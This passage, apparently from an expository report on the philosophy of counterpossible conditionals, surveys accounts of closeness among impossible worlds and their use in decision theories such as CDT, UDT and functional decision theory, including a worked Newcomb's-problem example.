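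Brogaard and Salerno object to the last step because it replaces "5 + (−5)" with "0", and non-vacuists already deny that one can always swap two expressions for the same thing inside a counterfactual. Their more important objection is that the earlier steps assume deductively closed worlds. At a world that is not deductively closed, 5 + 7 can be 13 without 5 + 5 being 11. For example, at one such world 5 + 7 is 13 and the man gave 0 right answers and not 1. Williamson would have to show that some world where the man gave both 0 and 1 right answers is closer, although that world seems to conflict with more of what we are holding fixed.

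This reply blocks the argument, but it depends heavily on the background facts. Most people can see without observation that if 5 + 7 is 13, then 5 + 6 is 12. Williamson's steps therefore look like a priori* implications, and under the second part of the rule, worlds that preserve them are closer. The non-vacuist's verdict is safe only if the background facts decide the case before that part applies, for instance because we hold fixed that the man did not give 1 right answer.

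Brogaard and Salerno also point out that Williamson uses counterpossibles himself. He writes that if all counterpossibles were false, "possibly A" would be equivalent to "if A were the case, A would be the case". On his own theory, it is impossible for all counterpossibles to be false, so it is equally true that if they were, the two would not be equivalent. Yet he evidently thought his choice of consequent mattered. A vacuist could answer that he was only stating what one can derive from the view that all counterpossibles are false, much as Dohrn suggests that textbook writers do.

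### What the rule implies

In *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, Baras (2019) takes Brogaard and Salerno's rule literally and proves several things about it. Adding any impossible antecedent A to the set of all actually true sentences gives a set in which everything except A is actually true, so only A can conflict with the background facts. No world where A is true can have fewer conflicts with those facts. Therefore, A is the only sentence that can conflict with them at any of the closest A-worlds.

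Suppose that some background fact formally implies B, and that A is not itself the negation of B. None of the closest A-worlds contains the negation of B, because it conflicts with that fact. Since worlds are maximal, the closest A-worlds must all contain B. "If A were the case, B would be the case" is therefore true, even if A and B are unrelated.

In the paraconsistent example, if the background facts of the conversation include the validity of explosion, Keep has fewer conflicts than Drop and the second step never applies. The rule then gives the verdict that Brogaard and Salerno introduced it to avoid. To prevent this, they have to leave the validity of explosion out of the background facts, although they counted it as a relevant truth when they argued against the simpler measure.

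What we hold fixed also cannot include the falsity of the antecedent. Suppose we hold fixed that paraconsistent logic is not correct. At the closest worlds where it is correct, the sentence "Paraconsistent logic is correct" is the only conflict with what we hold fixed. These worlds cannot contain the sentence's double negation, which would be another conflict, so they must contain its triple negation. It would then be true that if paraconsistent logic were correct, it would not not not be correct.

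When we suppose that a fact is false, it is reasonable to stop holding it fixed. But if the background facts do not rule out the antecedent, they do not conflict with it, and the closest worlds contain no conflicts. The first step then requires no counting, because a single conflict keeps a world from being among the closest.

None of this refutes the rule, since Brogaard and Salerno can choose the background facts accordingly. The second step is a more serious problem, because Baras shows that adding actual truths to a world never makes it more distant. The added sentences cannot conflict with the background facts, because both are true at the actual world. They also cannot remove an a priori* implication, because the world keeps every sentence it already had.

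Adding the sentence "Water is H₂O" to one of the closest worlds where water is not H₂O produces a world that is at least as close, and therefore also one of the closest. On the usual understanding, something *might* have been the case if it is true at one of the closest worlds. So if water had not been H₂O, it might have been H₂O. By the same construction, if paraconsistent logic were correct, explosion might still be valid.

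### Baras's repair

Under the second step, a world counts as closer for containing what its sentences imply, but not as more distant for also containing the opposite. Baras therefore replaces this step with a count of clashes, where a clash is a sentence that is formally inconsistent with an a priori implication of another sentence at the same world. The world where water both is and is not H₂O now correctly has a clash.

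A world with one clash has infinitely many. Suppose that a world contains P and Q, and that P a priori implies not-Q. Q presumably implies itself, so the world's sentences imply both Q and not-Q. Each sentence in the series "not-not-Q", "not-not-not-Q" and so on is inconsistent with either Q or not-Q. For each one, a maximal world contains either that sentence or its negation, so it has infinitely many clashes. Since every world has either no clashes or infinitely many, counting clashes again cannot rank the worlds that have them.

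With this repair, and assuming that we do not hold fixed anything that rules out the antecedent, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true in just three situations:

- B is the same sentence as A.
- The background facts formally imply B.
- Some world contains A and the background facts without any clash, and A and the background facts together a priori imply B or something that formally entails B.

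Baras cannot prove the last of these without a test for a priori implication, but it seems right. It also makes the ordering of worlds seem unnecessary, since we could just ask whether the consequent follows from the antecedent together with what we are holding fixed, provided that these fit together.

The repair also creates a problem for explicit contradictions. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true. But any maximal world where the antecedent holds contains either "It is raining" or its negation, and the antecedent implies both, so every such world contains a sentence that clashes with something the antecedent implies. Clashes therefore cannot help to rank these worlds by closeness. Unless the background facts settle whether it is raining, some of the closest worlds will contain only "It is not raining", and the conditional will be false.

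One could avoid this problem by giving up maximality, which Bjerring's argument already gives non-vacuists a reason to do. A world that did not have to contain every sentence or its negation could have a finite number of clashes. But the repaired rule counts only conflicts and clashes against a world, and a world that contains almost nothing has hardly any of either. A set containing just the sentence "Hobbes squared the circle" would be among the closest worlds, so nothing else would be true if Hobbes had squared the circle. To prevent this, the rule would also have to count agreement with the actual facts in a world's favour, which brings back the question of how to weigh one agreement against another.

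### Choosing the background facts

Baras objects that even if the repaired rule gives the right verdicts, it can be made to fit almost any verdict. Suppose we want a counterpossible to be true. If its consequent is actually true, we can call the consequent a background fact. If the consequent is actually false, we can say that the antecedent implies it a priori, perhaps together with other background facts. We can make similar choices if we want the conditional to be false.

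In the Hobbes example, the natural explanation is that we hold the children's indifference fixed. This explains why the world where he keeps his secret is closer than the one where they take an interest, but only by assuming that their indifference is one of the facts that matter. If we had thought the children would have cared, we could have left their indifference out of the facts we hold fixed.

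Brogaard and Salerno use this freedom themselves. They imagine a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes is XYZ and the last inhabitants die of thirst on the way to a lake. Philosophers deny that the inhabitants would have found water if they had reached the lake, but Brogaard and Salerno expect other people to say that they would have. They explain that philosophers hold fixed that water is H₂O and not XYZ, while other people usually don't. That is plausible, but they offer no way to tell what each group holds fixed except from its verdicts.

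This flexibility makes the absence of counterexamples less impressive, though Baras does not think it shows the account to be false. Ordinary counterfactuals depend on context too, as with Caesar's choice of weapons in Korea. But for many of them, Lewis ranked the kinds of similarity that matter, putting the avoidance of large violations of the laws of nature first. This ranking limits how freely one can adjust the theory to fit each new example.

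### Narrower measures

Baron (2022), in *Counterfactuals of Ontological Dependence*, offers a ranking of this sort for counterpossibles about things that exist because other things do. For example, if the number 2 had not existed, the set whose only member is 2 would not have existed either. Counting shared objects gives the wrong result here, much as counting truths did, because a world that lacks only the number 2 shares more objects with ours than a world that also lacks that set, the set containing that set, and so on without end.

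Baron calls the relation between the number and its set grounding, and ranks worlds by three priorities:

1. Avoid violations of the actual laws of grounding, which are general principles about what grounds what.
2. Match the actual world's fundamental entities, the ones that nothing else grounds.
3. Match its other entities.

If 2 is fundamental, a world without 2 or its set breaks no laws and loses one fundamental entity. A world that keeps the set without 2 is more distant, because the set is either grounded in nothing, which makes it an extra fundamental entity, or grounded in something else, which breaks a law. So the conditional "if 2 did not exist, its set would not exist" is true.

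Baron openly chooses his priorities for closeness to fit the verdicts he starts with. For example, he holds fixed that two things cannot ground each other, because otherwise the closest world might be one where the set containing 2 and the set containing that set ground each other. This method is open to a milder version of Baras's complaint. But once chosen, the priorities apply to every conditional about ontological dependence, including ones that Baron did not have in mind. He does not offer them as a way of judging all counterpossibles, so his account is less general.

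Schoonen (2016), in *Thinking the Impossible*, tries a measure of closeness based on logic, adapting an ordering that Jago devised for modelling belief. We choose a set of obvious impossibilities and a set of simple inference rules, then count the fewest steps from a world to one containing an obvious impossibility. The fewer the steps, the more distant the world. For instance, a contradiction follows almost immediately from the denial of "if p, then p", while the denial of a more complicated logical truth may take longer to refute. If the rules included simple arithmetic, the length of Williamson's derivation would matter, because a world where 5 + 7 is 13 would be less remote than a world where 0 is 1. But as Schoonen recognises, the ordering does not determine how blatant an impossibility it is for someone to square the circle.

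## What if a deterministic agent's algorithm chose otherwise?

An agent who compares two options asks what would happen if she took each, although she will take only one. If she could not have taken the other, the conditional about it is a counterpossible, and the dispute over counterpossibles affects what she should do.

### Physical laws and mathematical facts

Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and, together with the distant past, settle that a woman stays at home today. In the widest sense, she could still have gone out, because the laws or the past could have been different. There are possible worlds where she goes out, so we can use the standard theory to work out what would have happened if she had.

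Determinism still causes trouble for causal decision theory (CDT), on which agents should compare what their acts would bring about. On Lewis's view, the closest worlds where someone acts differently are like ours until just before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws occurs. In Arif Ahmed's example, a scientist has to endorse or deny a system of deterministic laws. She is almost certain that the laws hold, and she cares only about being right. If they hold and she endorses them, she is right, but she would also have been right if she had denied them, because they are false at the closest worlds where she does. If they hold and she denies them, she is wrong, but she would also have been wrong if she had endorsed them. Denying the laws is therefore never worse than endorsing them, so CDT permits it.

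In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) propose a solution that uses impossible worlds. (This is Timothy L. Williamson, not the defender of vacuism.) These worlds have the same past and laws as ours, but the scientist does what that past and those laws rule out. Such worlds have to be closer than possible worlds with slightly different laws, so Williamson and Sandgren reject Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. They also count further impossibilities against a world's closeness, which Brogaard and Salerno's rule does not. But they offer another solution that needs only possible worlds. On this solution, the scientist is betting on whether the *actual* world obeys the laws in question. Physical determinism therefore gives us no compelling reason to believe in impossible worlds.

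A decision algorithm is a function that takes an agent's situation and gives its choice. A computer running the algorithm could have broken down or run a different program, but the function itself could not have given a different output for the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been anything but 7336. If the algorithm outputs "stay", any conditional that begins "If the algorithm had output 'go'" is a counterpossible, because its antecedent contradicts a mathematical fact, as in Jenny's conditionals about decidability.

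According to vacuism, all these conditionals are true. If the algorithm had output "go", the agent would have gained $10, and it would also have gained $1 million and lost everything it owned. Every payoff follows from every act not taken, so the agent cannot rank its options. The problem remains even if the agent is unsure of its own output. Suppose it is 60% confident that its algorithm will not output "go". If the algorithm doesn't, every conditional about going is true, so the agent must give each of them a probability of at least 60%. The probabilities of incompatible payoffs then add up to more than 100%, so the agent cannot take a sensible average of the payoffs.

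A vacuist can reply that agents should compare their options in some other way, for example by asking what they can derive from assuming that they choose each one. This would resemble Dohrn's account of how readers judge the conditionals in computability textbooks. One of the first formal theories of such agents uses this method.

### Soares and Fallenstein's two formalisms

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers two identical deterministic agents that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the other agent's choice as independent, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so CDT recommends defecting. Soares and Fallenstein object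 that this means considering cases where identical algorithms give different outputs. If the outputs have to match, each agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both should cooperate.

They try to make this reasoning precise within updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Their graphical version starts from Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. CDT changes the node for the agent's act and traces the effects along the arrows. UDT needs a further node for the algorithm, with arrows to the acts of both agents. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both agents cooperate.

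Such a graph is difficult to construct. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It would also have to account for an opponent that copies its choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Even if the graph has the right nodes, Soares and Fallenstein have no general account of how changing one algorithm's output should affect the outputs of others, such as those of agents with an imperfect model of the first. This is much the same problem as deciding which impossible worlds are closest.

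The other version replaces the graph with a search for proofs. It treats the whole environment as a program that contains the agent and computes an outcome. UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and tries each available act for each outcome. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that if the agent's algorithm gives this act, the environment gives this outcome. It returns the first act for which there is a proof. In the example, there is no proof that either act leads to 3, but there is one that cooperating leads to 2, so UDT cooperates.

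No real program could always tell whether a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein are only trying to define the best choice. They are more concerned that the definition can give the wrong answer. For example, an agent might always output "Low" in an environment where High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that this agent does not output "Med", so in classical logic it also proves that if the agent outputs "Med", the outcome is 3. If UDT evaluates Med before High, it returns Med as the best act. These are material conditionals, but they are trivially true for the same reason that counterpossibles are under vacuism.

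The method does work when UDT analyses its own choice. If it were provable in arithmetic that UDT would not choose a certain act, it would also be provable that this act led to the best outcome. UDT would then choose the act, contradicting the proof, unless it had already found another act that provably led to the best outcome. So UDT cannot make false recommendations of this kind. But this depends on the agent being unable to prove in advance which act it will reject, and it does not explain in general what an algorithm's other outputs would lead to. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if the agent that always outputs "Low" chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

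### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) develop the graphical approach in *Functional Decision Theory*. According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose the output that would have the best results if its decision algorithm produced it. One of their main examples is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and nothing if she predicted two-boxing.

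Yudkowsky and Soares start from a formula for expected utility that FDT shares with its rivals:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

For each possible outcome o, we multiply its utility by the probability that it would come about if the agent did a, and then add up the results. Decision theories disagree about how to work out this probability. FDT's answer gives the following rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(F = a))

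P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for the agent's observations and V for the utility of the outcome. In the agent's model, the variable F represents the output of FDT when it runs on P, G and x. "do(F = a)" means setting that output to a and updating whatever depends on it. E is the resulting expected value.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on F. Setting F to one-boxing makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is $990,000. Setting it to two-boxing makes the box 99% likely to be empty, so the expected value is 1% of $1,001,000 plus 99% of $1,000, or $11,000. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing. CDT leaves the probability of a full box unchanged, so two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more.

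When the agent's algorithm actually one-boxes, setting F to two-boxing represents an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They would like an operator that updates probabilities on the supposition that a given logical sentence is true, but are unsure how to define one. Instead, they assume that the agent already has the right graph. They say that how to discover the graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Soares and Benjamin Levinstein make a similar admission in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

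Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, and an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions about its own output. The comparison with mathematicians suits an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do, since the conjecture may be false for all the mathematicians know. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want FDT to apply to an agent that is almost certain it will one-box, and when that agent considers two-boxing, it has to suppose something it takes to be false.

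### When the agent needs a counterpossible

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (24th Amsterdam Colloquium, 2024), Kocurek argues that this problem arises less often than it seems. "If the mayor had been a doctor" can be about the actual mayor or about whoever would have held the office. Similarly, "the agent's algorithm" can mean the function the agent actually uses or whichever function she uses at each world. On the second reading, her algorithm recommends two-boxing at some possible worlds, where she uses a different function. A reliable predictor would probably have foreseen her choice there, so FDT still recommends one-boxing, without involving a counterpossible. This reading suits most people, who do not know what function they use.

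An agent may be certain which algorithm it uses and certain that it would use the same one whatever that algorithm recommended. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness and thinks it may be reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code. When such an agent considers two-boxing, it has to suppose that its actual algorithm recommends two-boxing, which it does not, rather than that it uses a different algorithm. The assumption also violates the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, because the agent treats impossible worlds where its actual algorithm recommends two-boxing as closer than possible worlds where it uses another algorithm that does.

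An agent's knowledge of its own code is not enough to justify the assumption that it would have had the same code if it had chosen differently. Similarly, a woman who knows that she is at home need not think that she would still have been at home if she had caught her train. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares do not let the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary contingent claim. He complains that they give no reason for holding fixed the agent's knowledge that it follows FDT.

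Policy-dependent source code develops this thought into an alternative to counterpossibles about algorithms, which are often called logical counterfactuals. Suppose a robot learns its source code and then goes left. A policy is a rule that takes an agent's observations to its acts, and the same code cannot produce two policies. So if the robot had gone right after the same observations, its code would have been different, and it would not have seen the code it saw. This avoids contradiction, but it makes what the robot observes depend on what it does later. It may also make the robot consider the wrong worlds. Suppose that in its experience left has always paid $10 and right $5. The most plausible worlds where a robot with this history has code that makes it go right might be strange ones where going right pays $100, which would be a bad reason to go right in the actual world.

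Another option is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had gone right. While the robot is undecided, it can compare material conditionals, much as proof-based UDT does. But once it knows that it went left, every material conditional of the form "if the robot goes right, then ..." is true, so it can no longer use them to judge whether it chose well. An observer who knows the robot's output has the same problem. Material conditionals can also mislead the robot while it deliberates. If it becomes certain that it will go left, it can derive that something terrible will happen if it goes right, and go left for that reason.

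In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) suggests replacing the agent's function with a similar one that gives the other output, in the agent and in anything else that depends on that function, such as a predictor. The resulting situation is consistent. But Leong does not say how the new function must be similar, so we still need a measure of closeness, this time between functions.

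### Probabilities under impossible suppositions

Even with a suitable set of impossible worlds, FDT has to assign probabilities to what happens in them, and Schwarz doubts that it can. An agent supposing that its algorithm two-boxes should presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, including the Peano axioms. But if the algorithm actually one-boxes, elementary facts of this kind entail that the supposition is false. The agent is then certain of both the Peano axioms and something they rule out. This violates the probability axioms, which require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that entails it. The objection matters because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on James Joyce's theorem about expected utility, which assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent under a supposition.

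Kocurek illustrates the difficulty with an explicit contradiction. If we suppose "A and not-A", both A and not-A seem to get probability 1, although the probability of not-A should be 1 minus that of A. He replies that "not" has two meanings here. The agent's "not-A" is a sentence that can hold at an impossible world along with A. The theorist's "not-A" means that A does not hold at the world, which is false wherever A holds. If we state the axioms with the theorist's "not", A has probability 1 and its negation has probability 0, as required.

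The same treatment seems to work for arithmetic. A world can contain the axioms of arithmetic and the false claim about the algorithm without containing everything that follows from them, and we can distribute probability over such worlds in the usual way. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it makes coherence much less demanding. The probability axioms no longer require the agent to accept the consequences of its beliefs that its own language can express, so they do little to determine what it should expect if its algorithm two-boxes.

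Schwarz also worries about what else would change if the algorithm's output were different. Suppose that FDT gives one output for Newcomb's problem and another for some unrelated problem. If we can't hold the second output fixed when we imagine a different output for Newcomb's problem, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Kocurek, with Ethan Jerzak, proposes reinterpreting words instead of adding impossible worlds. To judge what would be true if a different logic were correct, we interpret words such as "not" differently and consider ordinary possible worlds described in those terms. More generally, we check whether the pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the antecedent true also make the consequent true. Kocurek and Jerzak show that, for a language with only simple sentences, connectives and counterfactuals, this gives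 the same logic as impossible worlds do. The proposal also helps explain how people can know that a counterpossible is true, since they can consider alternative meanings.

But there are many interpretations, and Kocurek leaves context to determine which are reasonable. He suggests that perhaps no ordering or graph suits every application, and that artificial agents could learn which ones work best in typical situations. Success in training would be a practical reason to use an ordering, but it would not show that the conditionals the ordering supports are true.

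### Two answers to Newcomb's problem

The following example is original to this report. Suppose an agent's algorithm in fact one-boxes and the predictor foresaw this, so the opaque box contains $1,000,000. To find out what would happen if the algorithm two-boxed, we can compare two impossible worlds, Full and Match.

| | Full | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's output | two-boxing | two-boxing |
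| Prediction | one-boxing | two-boxing |
| Opaque box | $1,000,000 | empty |
| Agent receives | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Conflicts if we hold the box's contents fixed | 0 | 1 |
| Conflicts if we hold fixed that the prediction matches the output | 1 | 0 |

Under Brogaard and Salerno's rule, a world's closeness depends first on how many background facts it conflicts with. If we hold the contents of the box fixed, Full is closer, and the agent would receive $1,001,000 by two-boxing, compared with $1,000,000 by one-boxing, so it should two-box. If we instead hold fixed that the prediction matches the output, Match is closer, and the agent would receive only $1,000 by two-boxing, so it should one-box.

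If we hold both facts fixed, Baras's result implies that neither Full nor Match is among the closest worlds, because each conflicts with one of the facts. At the closest worlds, the algorithm two-boxes, the box is full and the prediction still matches the output, so there is no clear reason to prefer either payoff.

The second step of the rule, which favours worlds that preserve a priori* implications, does not settle the question. Suppose that the predictor ran the agent's own algorithm on the same input. Anyone can infer that the same function gives the same output, and Full violates this implication. But if someone holds the contents of the box fixed, Full already has fewer conflicts, so they never reach the second step.

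Nolan's account permits both answers too. Full preserves more of what happened before the choice, while Match preserves the connection between the algorithm and the prediction. Speakers can reasonably care about either. The Strangeness of Impossibility Condition does not rank one above the other, since both worlds are impossible.

Supporters of CDT will say that we should hold the contents fixed because the agent cannot affect them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. The comparison is persuasive when the predictor runs the same algorithm, but less so when she relies on a rough impression of the agent's character. In either case, the argument for one-boxing comes from a view about what matters in a decision, and impossible worlds can represent that view and its rival equally well.

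### Recent work

Some recent work tries to keep FDT's recommendations without counterpossibles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that are part of the environment they predict. Such an agent evaluates an act by conditioning on it, or asking what is likely given that it performs the act. If it believes that other agents work similarly, it can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. This captures some of FDT's reasoning about twins and predictors. But ordinary conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero, as Soares and Fallenstein point out. This method therefore requires an agent that is uncertain what it will do.

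*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT and two-boxing with a series of problems that leads from a simple medical case to Newcomb's problem. In the medical case, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that the agent should smoke, as CDT recommends. In the next problem, the lesion affects the agent's decision rule instead of her desires. The paper argues that FDT should recommend smoking there too, because what other people with the same decision function do makes no difference to her. We can then ask anyone who rejects two-boxing where in the series they first disagree with CDT's recommendation. If they defend FDT, their answer would help to show when a connection between an algorithm and something else is worth holding fixed.

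*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a practical test for this. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for other processes that correspond to its own decision process, using evidence such as shared code, tests on many inputs or a predictor's record in randomised trials. It estimates how likely each correspondence is to be real, and departs from CDT only if relying on one would give a higher expected utility. The agent one-boxes if the predictor simulates it, but two-boxes if she only checks for a gene that usually goes with two-boxing.

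In the example, the test would give us a reason to hold the match fixed that does not depend on the verdict we want. Baras found no such reason in Brogaard and Salerno's account. The proposal sets counterpossibles aside, but the agent still compares ways of choosing that it will not adopt. If it is certain of its own code, it has to decide whether it is imagining different code or the same code with a different output.
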